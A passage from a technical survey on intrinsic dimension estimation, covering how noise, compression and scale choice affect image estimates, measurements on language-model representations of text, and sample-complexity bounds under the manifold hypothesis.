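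Noise distorts the distance to the nearest neighbour first. Huang and colleagues tested this on 24 manifolds with noise equal to 40% of the typical spacing between neighbours. When they replaced a distance ratio based on the nearest neighbour with one based on farther neighbours, the average error of their DANCo-type estimator fell from 27.7% to 17.6%.

### Rounding, compression and resizing

An 8-bit image stores brightness in steps of 1/255, so rounding produces an error with a standard deviation of about 0.0011. If the errors in different pixels are independent, the thickness formula gives about 38 extra dimensions for a small colour photograph at $\sigma = 0.01$ and less than one at $\sigma = 0.1$.

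At noise scales well below the step between adjacent pixel values, the estimate depends on how developers prepare the data. The stored images are isolated points on a grid, so an ideal network would return zero, the dimension of any finite set. If developers add random noise to the pixels, as they do for normalizing flows, the estimate is instead close to the ambient dimension, as LIDL's was. Tempczyk and colleagues compared the two treatments on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST at noise scales from 0.0001 to 10. The estimates agreed only once the noise scale was slightly above 0.011, ten times the standard deviation of the rounding error. In their 2025 paper, they argue that estimates made with noise much finer than the gap between data points are not meaningful, and they leave the exact effect of rounding as an open question.

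JPEG compression instead converts each block of 8 by 8 pixels into 64 frequency components and rounds those, usually with the largest steps for the finest detail. Many faint components become exactly zero, which removes directions of variation, including much of the sensor noise. The remaining components lie on a coarser grid. The estimated dimension at fine scales can therefore fall even when a viewer notices no change.

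Learned compression separates the effect of using fewer coordinates from the effect of storing them less precisely. *Lossy Image Compression with Compressive Autoencoders* (2017) reconstructed a photograph from a code with a third as many numbers as the original, and the loss was almost imperceptible. Rounding the code then produced visible flaws, so the precision of the coordinates mattered more to the viewer than how many there were.

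Resizing has a large effect because it reduces noise and the number of coordinates. Shrinking a photograph from 224 by 224 pixels to 32 by 32 averages 49 pixels into one, which divides independent noise by 7 and the number of coordinates by 49. With a thickness of 0.01 and $\sigma = 0.1$, the extra dimensions fall from about 1,490 to 0.6. Shrinking also blurs away real detail, so the lower estimates that Pope and colleagues got from resized ImageNet photographs do not show how much of the drop came from removing noise.

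### Choosing a scale

The most common rule, introduced earlier with Gride, is to look for a plateau, a range of scales over which the estimate stays constant. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) reviews several versions, including one based on a gap in the eigenvalues of local PCA. These versions work when the data vary widely in a few directions and very little in the rest. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2021) tested Gride on 50,000 noisy points from a two-dimensional Gaussian. The estimate was about 2.85 when the distance between neighbours equalled the width of the noise, and it settled near 2 at larger distances.

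A plateau need not exist. If the data are Gaussian with standard deviation $a_i$ along axis $i$, the argument behind the thickness formula gives an estimate of

$$\sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{a_i^2}{a_i^2+\sigma^2}.$$

Suppose $D = 3{,}072$ and the variance along the $i$-th axis is $1/i$. The estimated dimension is 8 at $\sigma = 1$, 345 at $\sigma = 0.1$ and 2,679 at $\sigma = 0.01$, and it keeps rising as $\sigma$ shrinks. Photographs behave somewhat like this, because broad patterns account for most of the variance and finer ones for steadily less.

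Di Noia, Macocco and colleagues (2024) report in *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* that real digits show no clear plateau either. Their method, ABIDE, chooses the scale separately for each point. It adds neighbours until a statistical test finds that the density around the next one differs from the density around the point. The test needs a dimension to calculate volumes, so ABIDE starts with the TwoNN estimate, then alternates between choosing neighbourhoods and re-estimating the dimension until the estimate settles.

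On an artificial two-dimensional surface with noise in 20 dimensions, ABIDE lowered the estimated dimension from about 5 to 2.35. On MNIST, it lowered the estimate from 15.19 to 13.47, using 6.5 neighbours on average. A test of the model's fit to MNIST gave a p-value of about $10^{-55}$, so the digits clearly violate the model's assumptions, although in large samples such tests detect even small violations.

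Kamkari and colleagues look for a knee in FLIPD's curve of estimates against noise, but the curve can have more than one. Their example is a "string within a doughnut", a circle running through the middle of a torus. For points on the torus, the curve has one knee at dimension 2 and another at dimension 1, because the torus looks like a ring from far enough away. Both dimensions are correct at their own scales, but an algorithm that returns one knee gives only one of them.

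Some features of the curve don't correspond to any dimension. For two parallel lines one unit apart, a formula from the 2025 paper by Tempczyk and colleagues gives an estimate that rises from 1 to about 1.56 at $\sigma \approx 0.63$, then returns to 1. Errors in the network can also distort the curve. *Local Hessian Spectral Filtering for Robust Intrinsic Dimension Estimation* reported that FLIPD returned negative dimensions at some noise scales for simple shapes of at most three dimensions placed in a 784-dimensional space.

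A third approach sets the scale by how much error people will tolerate, such as the smallest change a viewer notices. Suppose we store each image as the index of its closest match in a random list of images. If $P(\delta)$ is the probability that two random images differ by less than $\delta$, the list needs about $1/P(\delta)$ entries to contain a match within $\delta$, and each image takes $\log_2(1/P(\delta))$ bits. Halving $\delta$ adds about one bit for each dimension the data have at that scale.

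*Pairwise distortion distribution for compression and quantization* (2026) develops this link for any measure of difference between images, so a user could choose one that matches human vision. *Pairwise Distortion Distribution with Graph-Based Importance Sampling* (Chen, Nuzman and Jalali, 2026) derives upper and lower bounds on several kinds of dimension from the same distribution.

The threshold depends on the viewer, the screen and the viewing distance. The number of images also limits what pair counts can measure. The 60,000 MNIST training images form 1.8 billion pairs, so the smallest probability that pair counts can detect corresponds to about 31 bits per image. Reproducing a photograph without visible loss takes far more bits, so a photograph collection of this size would run out of close pairs well before the tolerance reached the limit of human vision.

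Each rule can fail, so it is better to report the whole curve than one point on it. *A scale-based approach to finding effective dimensionality in manifold learning* (2007) proposed this, and suggested using the values at small scales to learn about the noise.

### Real information or noise

A high dimension at a fine scale may come from real detail in the images or from noise that no task needs. The estimate alone cannot distinguish the two. The thickness formula depends only on how widely the data vary in a direction, so variation from blades of grass counts the same as sensor noise of equal amplitude.

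Sensor noise is too small to explain the high dimension of some photographs. Guth and colleagues found that images full of dense texture had nearly all of their 4,096 possible dimensions even at fairly large noise scales. Sensor noise of 0.01 would add only about 160 dimensions at $\sigma = 0.05$, and shrinking the photographs to 64 by 64 pixels had probably averaged much of that noise away. Most of the dimensions must therefore come from the texture, and anyone who wants to store or reproduce such images exactly has to account for them.

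The high estimates for MNIST may come from small, independent variations in the grey level of each inked pixel. Estimates made at a fine enough scale would include this variation, even though it doesn't help a person read the digit. An average digit has only about 150 non-zero pixels out of 784, and the model-based estimates of 130 to 182 are close to one dimension per inked pixel. The match could be a coincidence, and no published experiment has tested this explanation.

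People still recognise the object in a photograph after changes too small to notice, so recognition does not require the finest scale. Neural classifiers do respond to such changes, as adversarial examples show, even though the changes are irrelevant to the task. For recognition, the more useful figure is the dimension at the coarsest scale that leaves the objects identifiable, which may be far below the dimension at the scale of a single brightness step.

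Measuring the noise directly would help show how much of an estimate it explains. Two photographs of the same still scene, taken from a tripod with the same settings, differ only by noise, so the standard deviation of their difference divided by $\sqrt2$ gives the thickness $s$. The formula then gives the number of dimensions that noise of this size would add at any scale. An estimate well above that number suggests variation in the scenes or errors in the network.

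## Measuring language datasets

Text has no natural distance like the one between two photographs of the same size, which can be compared as lists of brightness values. Counting the positions where two strings differ works for DNA sequences that line up letter by letter, but inserting one word near the start of a paragraph shifts every word after it, so two nearly identical paragraphs can differ at most positions. The count also ignores meaning. "The doctor was late" and "The physician was delayed" mean nearly the same thing but differ in half their words.

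Researchers run the text through a language model, a neural network that predicts the next token, and estimate the intrinsic dimension of the vectors it computes. The result depends on the model as well as the text.

The researcher also has to choose what counts as a point. A language model represents each token of its input as a vector, usually of several hundred to several thousand numbers, which each layer updates. Some studies treat all the token vectors of one text as a cloud of points, which gives each text its own dimension. Others represent each text by one vector, usually that of its last token, and measure the dimension of a whole collection of texts. The researcher can also use the model's output, the probability it gives to every possible next token, instead of its internal vectors. An estimate of 10 for the tokens of one essay therefore describes something different from an estimate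 of 10 for a collection of essays.

Strictly, all of these sets have dimension zero, so every value below describes the data at the scale of the distances between the measured points.

### Text as a path through next-word distributions

Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2024), in *Correlation Dimension of Natural Language in a Statistical Manifold*, treated a book as a path. After each word, a language model gives a probability $p(w)$ to every word $w$ in its vocabulary, so a book of 150,000 words becomes a sequence of 150,000 probability distributions. They measured the distance between two distributions $p$ and $q$ with the Fisher–Rao distance:

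$$d(p,q) = 2\arccos\left(\sum_w \sqrt{p(w)\,q(w)}\right).$$

The Fisher-Rao distance between two word distributions is 0 if they are identical and $\pi$ if they have no word in common. The correlation dimension is then computed from the distances between all pairs of distributions. If the number of pairs within distance $r$ of each other grows as $r^d$ for small $r$, the correlation dimension is $d$.

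The next-word distribution summarizes the full state, which consists of the model's probabilities for every possible continuation of the text. Two states can have the same next-word distribution but differ further ahead, so Du and Tanaka-Ishii present their estimate as a lower bound on the dimension of the full states.

They also left out every position where a single word had a probability of one half or more. For an English translation of *Don Quixote*, including these positions made the slope at short distances fall below 2. Without them, the slope was 6.42 and stayed constant while the share of close pairs fell from about one in ten to about one in a hundred million, which corresponds to only about a tenfold range of distances. The value of 6.42 therefore describes only the positions where the next word is uncertain.

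The results for 144 books, all computed with GPT-2 XL, an older model of about 1.5 billion parameters, were similar across four languages.

| Language | Books | Mean dimension | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 16 | 5.84 | 0.70 |
| English | 80 | 6.39 | 0.40 |
| Chinese | 32 | 6.81 | 0.58 |
| Japanese | 16 | 7.30 | 0.41 |

Du and Tanaka-Ishii summarise these values as a common dimension of about 6.5. By the doubling rule, they interpret this to mean that halving the distance at which two contexts count as the same multiplies the number of distinct contexts by about $2^{6.5} \approx 90$. The average for English books stayed the same when they used other models, from the smallest GPT-2 to one with 34 billion parameters. Shuffling the words of the books raised the average to 13.0.

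A shortage of data probably contributes little to the low estimate of 6.5. With 150,000 points and distances down to a tenth of the largest, the Eckmann–Ruelle limit on the correlation dimension is about 10.4. The estimate for shuffled text exceeds this limit, so it may be too low, and the real gap between ordered and shuffled text may be wider.

Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2025), in *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models*, repeated the measurement using the straight-line distance between vectors of log-probabilities instead. Logarithms give rare words much more weight, since a fall from one in a million to one in ten million counts as much as a fall from 50% to 5%. For articles from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the estimates settled near 6.5 as the models' predictions improved, close to the 6.57 that the 2024 method had given for articles from the same source.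 The estimates could have differed widely between models, because training barely corrects a model's errors on such rare words.

Program code in Python, Java and C had a dimension of about 5. Shuffled text had a dimension above 10, and a random process in which each outcome becomes more likely every time it occurs had a dimension below 2. Among these, the more repetitive and predictable sequences had lower dimensions.

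The estimate also depends on how much preceding text the model is given. With one token of context, the dimension was about 3. The model can then produce only as many distributions as its vocabulary has tokens, so this value describes the spacing of a finite set. The dimension rose to about 8 at 32 tokens and fell to about 6.5 with longer contexts. Du and Tanaka-Ishii suggest that a little context lets the model distinguish more situations, and that a lot of context lets it recognise which differences do not matter.

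Earlier studies reviewed in the 2025 paper found dimensions of about 8 to 20 for paragraphs and about 20 for individual words. They gave each word the same vector wherever it appeared, so their values are not directly comparable with 6.5.

### Single texts as clouds of token vectors

Tulchinskii and colleagues measured the dimension of individual texts in *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Robust Detection of AI-Generated Texts* (2023). For each text of about 300 tokens, they computed a vector for every token with RoBERTa, a language model that reads a whole text at once, and estimated the dimension of the resulting cloud of vectors.

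Their estimator, the persistent homology dimension, uses the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that connects all the points. If $n$ points fill a $d$-dimensional region evenly, neighbours lie about $n^{-1/d}$ apart. The tree has $n-1$ links, so its total length grows as

$$n \cdot n^{-1/d} = n^{1-1/d}.$$

Quadrupling the number of points doubles the length of the tree in two dimensions and multiplies it by about 3.5 in ten. The method draws random subsets of different sizes, plots the logarithm of tree length against the logarithm of the subset size $n$, and fits a line with slope $\kappa$. The estimated dimension is $1/(1-\kappa)$.

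Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts*, applied this estimator to about 173,000 human and machine-written texts. They used token vectors from three models, and the ranking of genres was nearly the same with each. With the language model Gemma, the averages were:

| Type of text | Mean dimension |
|---|---|
| Scientific and technical writing | 7.5–8 |
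| News and encyclopedia articles | 8–9 |
| Essays, opinion and fiction | 9–10.5 |

Harder texts also had a higher intrinsic dimension. In a separate set of 189 texts, each written at three difficulty levels, the average was 9.5 for the elementary versions and 12.5 for the advanced ones.

Scientific text may have a low dimension simply because it repeats its technical terms. Pedashenko and colleagues conclude more broadly that scientific text is simple for language models to represent, while fiction needs more degrees of freedom, but their results suggest the narrower explanation. The dimension was higher for texts with a more varied vocabulary and lower for texts that repeat words from sentence to sentence. It hardly changed when they altered texts in ways that destroyed the meaning but kept the pattern of repetition. Repeated words tend to have similar vectors, so they add many short links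 to the tree, which slows its growth and lowers the estimate.

Estimates from four methods, including MLE and TwoNN, mostly fell between 5 and 15, but Pedashenko and colleagues had removed any text whose persistent homology estimate was outside 2 to 18. Each text's cloud also contains only a few hundred tokens. If 300 points fill a ten-dimensional ball evenly, the nearest neighbour of a point at the centre is typically 57% of the way to the edge. With so few points, the estimates can show that one text has a lower estimated dimension than another, but they can hardly distinguish a true dimension of 30 from one of 100.

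Tulchinskii and colleagues used the dimension of a text as the only input to a classifier that separates human from machine writing. Text from early GPT models had a lower dimension than human text. Pedashenko and colleagues, citing a 2024 study, report that the gap has narrowed for newer models. They also dispute the earlier finding that the dimension of human text is stable across subject areas. If genre alone changes the average dimension by up to three, a threshold that works for essays may classify a human-written scientific abstract as machine-written.

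*Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (Arnold, 2025) applies TwoNN to the token vectors of 150-token passages. A passage from a website's privacy policy had a dimension of 2.08, and a travel description of a bay in Malawi had 9.07. Arnold then gave language models the start of passages from their training data and checked whether the models completed the passages word for word. Among passages with fewer than ten copies in the data, those with higher dimension were less likely to be memorised. Among passages with hundreds of copies, dimension made almost no difference. Legal boilerplate is repetitive as well as low-dimensional, so the experiment does not show which of the two properties makes it easier to memorise.

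### Variations on one text

Another way to measure dimension is to count the directions in which the meaning of one text can change. McMillan, Talwar and Zhou (2026) did this for biomedical texts from PubMed in *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering*. They asked a language model to write 3,000 variations of one text. A separate model turned each variation into a vector of 768 numbers, from which they subtracted the vector of the original. They then counted how many principal components were needed to account for 80% of the total squared length of these differences.

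The count depended on the model that wrote the variations and on its temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are. At temperatures from 0.6 to 1.4, it ranged from 4 to 32 for Llama-3.2-1B and from 10 to 21 for Mistral-7B. For GPT-2, tested on three PubMed texts, the count grew with temperature, to about 20 at the higher settings.

These are linear counts, with the same weaknesses that PCA has on images. Curvature can make them too high, and the 80% threshold can make them far too low by leaving out directions with little variance.

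McMillan and colleagues adapted their procedure from a study of image generators, which found an effective dimension of about 150 for variations of an image, about ten times the figure for text. The gap suggests that rewriting a text moves its vector in fewer major directions than redrawing a picture does. But the two studies used different generators and different vectors, so the gap may reflect those choices as much as the data. A text's vector also omits differences that its embedding model does not encode, such as small changes in wording.

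### The rise and fall across layers

Many researchers estimate the intrinsic dimension of the vectors inside a language model, one layer at a time, rather than that of its output. The estimated dimension usually rises through the early layers, peaks near the middle and then falls or levels off. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, found a high-dimensional phase of this kind in five language models on three datasets. The vectors in this phase were the first to work well as input for other language tasks, and one model's vectors could predict another's. The phase began at an earlier layer in models that predicted text better. Cheng and colleagues interpret the phase as the stage where the model first forms a full linguistic abstraction of its input.

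Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, estimates intrinsic dimension in six smaller models. Mabrok ran each model on Wikipedia passages and collected about 1,800 token vectors per layer. The peak estimates exclude the layer before any processing, where the MLE gave inflated values.

| Model | Coordinates | TwoNN, peak | MLE, peak | MLE, final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
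| GPT-2 | 768 | 19.2 | 23.1 | 11.2 |
| OPT-125M | 768 | 19.5 | 25.0 | 15.4 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 21.7 | 27.0 | 17.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 20.2 | 27.0 | 14.7 |
| OPT-1.3B | 2,048 | 20.9 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 22.1 | 29.8 | 14.1 |

The peaks are only 1 to 4% of the number of coordinates, which Mabrok treats as confirmation that the vectors lie on a low-dimensional manifold. The small sample cannot be the only reason for the low values, because TwoNN would return roughly 150 for 1,800 vectors from a Gaussian that spreads equally in all 768 dimensions, and roughly 250 for one that does so in 2,048.

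The true dimension at this scale is still probably above 20. The sphere formula used earlier for images gives an estimate of about 22 for 1,800 points spread evenly over a 30-dimensional sphere, and uneven density can lower the estimate much further. Token vectors whose variance falls off gradually over hundreds of directions could also produce estimates near 20 without lying on any low-dimensional manifold.

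Domenichelli, Macocco and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models*, measured dimension around individual texts instead of for a whole layer. They represented each excerpt of at most 100 tokens by the vector of its last token. They found its 1,000 nearest neighbours among 15,000 reference excerpts and estimated the dimension with expected simplex skewness, which uses the shapes of triangles. In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the average dimension rose from an early layer to a middle one, then fell or levelled off.

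Estimates varied widely between excerpts at the same layer. Technical passages with many common nouns and long words tended to have lower estimates than narrative passages with more pronouns and verbs. A statistical model given 46 properties of each excerpt, such as its length and share of nouns, explained 44 to 55% of the variation at the middle layer and about 25% at the early one. Pedashenko and colleagues also found this contrast between technical and narrative writing, even though one study measured the tokens within a text and the other measured the texts around it.

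The neighbourhoods in this study were large. If 15,000 points evenly filled a 20-dimensional ball, the 1,000 nearest the centre would reach 87% of the way to the edge. Domenichelli and colleagues chose this size because smaller neighbourhoods gave unstable results. They caution that the scores describe the geometry around a vector, not how complex the language is.

### The Lipschitz objection

Schulte and Rügamer argue that the rise through the early layers cannot be a rise in the true dimension. Their argument uses the pointwise dimension $d_\mu(x)$, which measures how fast the probability inside a small ball around $x$ grows with its radius. Suppose a layer $f$ is Lipschitz and stretches distances by at most a factor $L$. Let $\mu$ be the distribution of the layer's inputs and $\nu$ the distribution of its outputs. The lemma states that, for almost every $x$ where both dimensions exist,

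$$d_\nu(f(x)) \le d_\mu(x).$$

To see why, take a small ball of radius $\rho$ around $x$. The layer sends every point in it to within $L\rho$ of $f(x)$, so the ball of radius $L\rho$ around $f(x)$ holds at least as much probability as the original ball:

$$\nu(B(f(x), L\rho)) \ge \mu(B(x,\rho)).$$

Taking logarithms and dividing by $\log(L\rho)$, which is negative for small $\rho$, reverses the inequality:

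$$\frac{\log \nu(B(f(x), L\rho))}{\log (L\rho)} \le \frac{\log \mu(B(x,\rho))}{\log\rho + \log L}.$$

As $\rho$ shrinks, $\log L$ becomes negligible next to $\log\rho$, so the left side tends to the dimension of the outputs and the right side to the dimension of the inputs. A layer can flatten or fold the data, but it cannot add independent directions of variation.

Most of the usual components of a network are Lipschitz, including linear maps, common activation functions and normalisation. Standard self-attention, the operation through which tokens exchange information in a language model, is not Lipschitz over all possible inputs, but it is on any bounded set of inputs, so the lemma still applies there. Applying the lemma to each layer in turn shows that the dimension cannot increase as data pass through the network.

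Schulte and Rügamer then estimated the intrinsic dimension of 10,000 Wikipedia passages as represented in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. They used the last token's vector at each layer and the Gride estimator, which compares distances to nearer and farther neighbours. The estimates rose in the early layers of all three models.

For image classifiers the contradiction is direct, because each layer takes the whole output of the previous layer as its input. The argument has a gap for language models, because a layer computes the last token's new vector from the vectors of all the tokens. The lemma therefore limits the dimension of all the vectors taken together, but the last token's vector can gain dimensions by taking in information from earlier tokens. The excerpts in the study by Domenichelli and colleagues show how this can happen. Each one stops at the end of a sentence, so its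 last token is usually a full stop. Before the first layer, most excerpts would have the same last vector, and their last vectors could differ only after attention had brought in the earlier words.

Schulte and Rügamer's other result, that the vectors have dimension zero at every layer, rules out a rise in dimension in the strict sense. Neither result restricts the dimension measured at a fixed scale. For example, points about 0.01 apart on a strip 1 unit long and 0.001 wide look one-dimensional. If a layer widens the strip a thousandfold, it looks two-dimensional, although its dimension was always two. The rise across layers may similarly occur because the network amplifies differences that were already present but too small to affect the distances between neighbours.

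### What drives the pattern

Schulte and Rügamer examined the distances between the vectors of different passages to explain why the estimates of intrinsic dimension rise in the early layers. These distances grow as the vectors pass through the layers. In the early layers, the distances to the nearest neighbours grow by about the same amount as those to the 32nd and 64th neighbours, so the ratios between them shrink towards 1 and the estimates rise.

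If a point's tenth neighbour is at distance 10 and its twentieth at 10.7, the ratio is 1.07, which gives a dimension of about 10. Adding 10 to both distances lowers the ratio to 1.035 and raises the estimate to about 20. Doubling both distances instead would leave the ratio and the estimate unchanged. In later layers the distances to farther neighbours grow slightly faster than those to nearer ones, and the estimates fall a little.

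Schulte and Rügamer found that the distances between neighbouring vectors grow through the layers in nearly the same pattern as the lengths of the vectors. They ruled out two other possible explanations for the growing distances. The number of coordinates stays at 4,096 in every layer of all three models, and the average cosine similarity between passages barely changes, staying near 0.2 for Llama and Mistral and near 0.8 for Pythia. They suggest that the model moves the last token's vector to a different region for each passage because it needs the passage's context to predict the next word.

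Growth in length alone would not change the ratios if it stretched every direction equally. Schulte and Rügamer therefore also measured how evenly the variance is spread over the linear directions. Let $p_i$ be the share of the total variance along the $i$-th principal component. The von Neumann entropy is

$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i,$$

which is zero when all the variance lies along one direction and largest when every direction has an equal share. Across the layers of the three models, the entropy rose and fell in nearly the same pattern as the Gride estimates. Image classifiers showed a similar match.

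They conclude that the layer-by-layer estimates mainly reflect how widely the variance is spread over linear directions. Their evidence is that the curves look similar, and they did not test whether changing the spread changes the estimates. This explanation is compatible with the findings of Cheng and colleagues, because vectors that spread over more directions in the middle layers could well be more useful for other tasks. If it is right, a peak of 20 or 30 is not a count of the independent ways in which texts vary.

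### No counterpart to the high image values

All of these studies estimated dimension from distances or angles between vectors, or by counting principal components. None of them trained a diffusion model or a normalizing flow on text, although that approach raised the estimate for MNIST from about 13 to 152. The case that language has a much higher dimension than these estimates is based on the known tendency of distance-based estimators to return low values, rather than on a direct measurement.

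That tendency matters most for clouds of a few hundred tokens, and a good deal for layer estimates from 1,800 vectors. It matters least for the correlation dimension of 6.5, where the samples are large and the same method gave 13 for shuffled text. But 6.5 is still a lower bound, because the next-word distribution misses differences between contexts that only show up later in the text.

Model-based estimators such as LIDL cannot be applied directly to text, even though a language model gives a probability to every string. They rely on how the density around a point changes as Gaussian noise spreads the data, and words are discrete, so a small amount of Gaussian noise cannot be added to them. A researcher could instead train a diffusion model on the vectors inside a language model and apply the denoising loss or FLIPD to it, but the result would again depend on the chosen model and layer.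 Scaling laws, which describe how a language model's error falls as its training data grow, offer a more indirect way to estimate dimension, because some theories link the rate of that fall to the dimension of the data.

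## What dimension implies for the number of examples needed

A learner can predict well at a new point if it has seen a training example nearby and the quantity it predicts changes slowly. Nearby examples are rare in high dimensions, so the number of examples needed grows quickly with dimension.

Let $f$ be the function to learn, such as the probability that a photograph shows a cat. Assume only that $f$ is Lipschitz, so that moving a distance $r$ changes its value by at most $Lr$ for some constant $L$. The simplest way to predict $f$ at a new point is to copy its value at the nearest training example. The error is at most $\varepsilon$ if that example lies within $\varepsilon/L$, so it is at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere if balls of radius $\varepsilon/L$ around the training points cover the space. *SurCo* (2022), a paper on optimisation, states this as a lemma.

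On a $d$-dimensional manifold, a small ball of radius $\delta$ covers a patch whose volume is proportional to $\delta^d$. Covering the manifold therefore takes a number of balls proportional to $\delta^{-d}$, and setting $\delta = \varepsilon/L$ gives

$$n \propto \left(\frac{L}{\varepsilon}\right)^d, \qquad \varepsilon \propto L\,n^{-1/d}.$$

Randomly placed examples leave some gaps, which adds only a logarithmic factor.

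Halving the error means halving the radius of the balls, which takes $2^d$ times as many examples. This factor is about $7\times10^7$ for $d = 26$, the highest MLE estimate for CIFAR-10, and about $6\times10^{45}$ for $d = 152$, the normal bundle estimate for MNIST. Ten times as much data lowers the error by 8.5% in 26 dimensions and by 1.5% in 152.

No method can beat this rate if it can rely only on the Lipschitz property. *Geometric Deep Learning* (Bronstein, Bruna and colleagues, 2021) illustrates why. Split a $d$-dimensional space into its $2^d$ quadrants and place a small bump in each, pointing up or down at random. Seeing one bump gives no information about the others, so a learner has to guess in every quadrant where it has no examples. A finer grid with $m$ cells per side has $m^d$ bumps of height about $1/m$, so getting the error below that height takes about $m^d$ examples.

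The rate is how fast the error falls as examples are added, and the starting level depends on $L$. If $f$ changes by less than $\varepsilon$ across the whole dataset, one example is enough to predict $f$ to within $\varepsilon$ in any dimension.

### Intrinsic dimension in place of the number of pixels

The number of pixels does not appear in this count, because the balls only have to cover the manifold. Narayanan and Mitter (2010), in *Sample Complexity of Testing the Manifold Hypothesis*, proved a similar result for fitting a manifold to data with nearly the smallest possible squared error. The number of random samples that suffices does not depend on the ambient dimension, and their bound grows polynomially with the curvature and exponentially with the intrinsic dimension. For classification, Narayanan and Niyogi (2009), in *On the sample complexity of learning smooth cuts on a manifold*,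 bounded the number of samples needed to separate two classes with a smooth boundary. This bound is also exponential in the intrinsic dimension.

These theorems need more than a low dimension. Narayanan and Mitter also assume upper bounds on the manifold's volume and curvature. A curve of length about $\delta^{-99}$ can pass within $\delta$ of every point in a 100-dimensional unit cube. Covering that curve takes about $\delta^{-100}$ balls of radius $\delta$, as many as covering the cube, although the curve has dimension 1.

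Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan (2013) replace the bound on curvature with a bound on the reach in *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis*. The reach is the largest distance r such that every point closer than r to the manifold has a unique nearest point on it. A circle of radius 1 has reach 1. A rolled-up sheet whose layers are 0.1 apart has a reach of at most 0.05, however gently it curves, because a point halfway between two layers is equally close to both.

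Neural networks need separate proofs that they adapt to low-dimensional data. *Nonparametric Regression on Low-Dimensional Manifolds using Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) lists three independent works that give such proofs for deep networks, by Schmidt-Hieber, by Nakada and Imaizumi, and by Cloninger and Klock. Such theorems usually concern the network that fits the training data best within some class, and don't show whether ordinary training finds that network.

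The theorems also use different definitions of dimension. Nakada and Imaizumi use the box-counting dimension, also called the Minkowski dimension, which does not require the data to lie on a manifold. *On the Intrinsic Dimensions of Data in Kernel Learning* (2026) compares this dimension with an effective dimension that depends on the learning method, and notes that no general theory yet covers all algorithms that adapt to low-dimensional data.

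For diffusion models, Azangulov, Rousseau and Deligiannidis (2024), in *Convergence of Diffusion Models Under the Manifold Hypothesis in High-Dimensions*, proved that, up to logarithmic factors, the error falls as

$$n^{-(\alpha+1)/(2\alpha+d)},$$

where $\alpha$ measures the smoothness of the density on the manifold. The error is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to move to turn the generated distribution into the real one. At $\alpha = 1$, halving it takes about 16,000 times more data in 26 dimensions and $1.5\times10^{23}$ times more in 152.

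The proof requires a compact, smooth manifold whose reach stays above some minimum, and a density between two positive bounds, so that no region of the manifold is nearly empty. It also requires the ambient dimension $D$, here the number of pixels, to grow no faster than some power of the number of images $n$. An earlier bound had the same dependence on $n$ but an extra factor of $D^{\alpha+d/2}$. For MNIST, with $D = 784$, $d = 13$ and $\alpha = 1$, that factor is about $5\times10^{21}$, which is too large for the bound to guarantee anything.

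Rates of this kind do not determine how many images a generator needs to reach a given quality, because their constants are rarely known. *How Much Data Is Enough?* (2025) notes that principal component analysis has explicit finite-sample guarantees, but that no general guarantees in terms of intrinsic dimension exist for the accuracy and calibration of modern generative models.

### If the dimension is in the hundreds

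The Lipschitz rate implies that if MNIST had dimension 152, its 60,000 training images would bring the error only 7% below the error from a single image. With $d = 13$, they would cut it by a factor of 2.3. The best classifiers get more than 99.8% of test digits right, so the Lipschitz property and a low dimension do not explain the success of learning on MNIST, even if the lowest estimates are correct.

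Favero's doctoral thesis, *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), also concludes that the manifold hypothesis alone does not explain the efficiency of deep learning, because the intrinsic dimension of visual data is often in the tens or hundreds. Favero cites Pope and colleagues for this range, but their highest estimate for a natural dataset was 43, and the estimates in the hundreds come from generative models. Favero also makes an argument that does not depend on the disputed values. Kernel methods, which predict from a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples, can exploit smoothness and low dimension, but they often do much worse than deep networks on the same tasks, so the networks must be using some further structure.

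The relevant dimension also depends on the acceptable error. The covering argument uses balls of radius $\varepsilon/L$, and directions in which the data vary by much less than this radius add almost nothing to the number of balls. A high dimension measured at a fine noise scale therefore increases the number of examples needed only if the function depends on fine detail or the user wants a very small error.

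### Smooth targets

A smoother function lets the learner interpolate between distant examples. Favero gives an error rate of $n^{-s/d}$ for a function with $s$ derivatives, so halving the error takes $2^{d/s}$ times as much data. If the labels are noisy, the classical rate is $n^{-s/(2s+d)}$, and this multiplier is four times larger. The table shows the multiplier without noise.

| Dimension | 1 derivative | 3 derivatives | 10 derivatives |
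|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 8,192 | 20 | 2.5 |
| 26 | $7\times10^7$ | 406 | 6 |
| 43 | $9\times10^{12}$ | 21,000 | 20 |
| 152 | $6\times10^{45}$ | $2\times10^{15}$ | 38,000 |

Smoothness removes the problem only if the number of derivatives, $s$, grows in proportion to $d$, which Favero and Bronstein et al. both consider unrealistic. But the number required depends heavily on which estimate of $d$ is right.

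Spigler, Geiger and Wyart (2019), in *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods*, trained kernel methods to tell odd digits from even ones in MNIST, and one group of five classes from the other five in CIFAR-10. With either of two kernels, the mean squared error fell with the number of training examples $n$ roughly as $n^{-0.4}$ for MNIST and $n^{-0.1}$ for CIFAR-10.

To interpret these exponents, they analysed random functions of known smoothness $s$. In $d$ dimensions, the number of waves with frequency up to $w$ grows as $w^d$, so $n$ examples can determine the waves up to a frequency of about $n^{1/d}$. The remaining error is the energy in the higher frequencies. If the kernel is suitable, the squared error falls as $n^{-\beta}$ with $\beta = 2s/d$.

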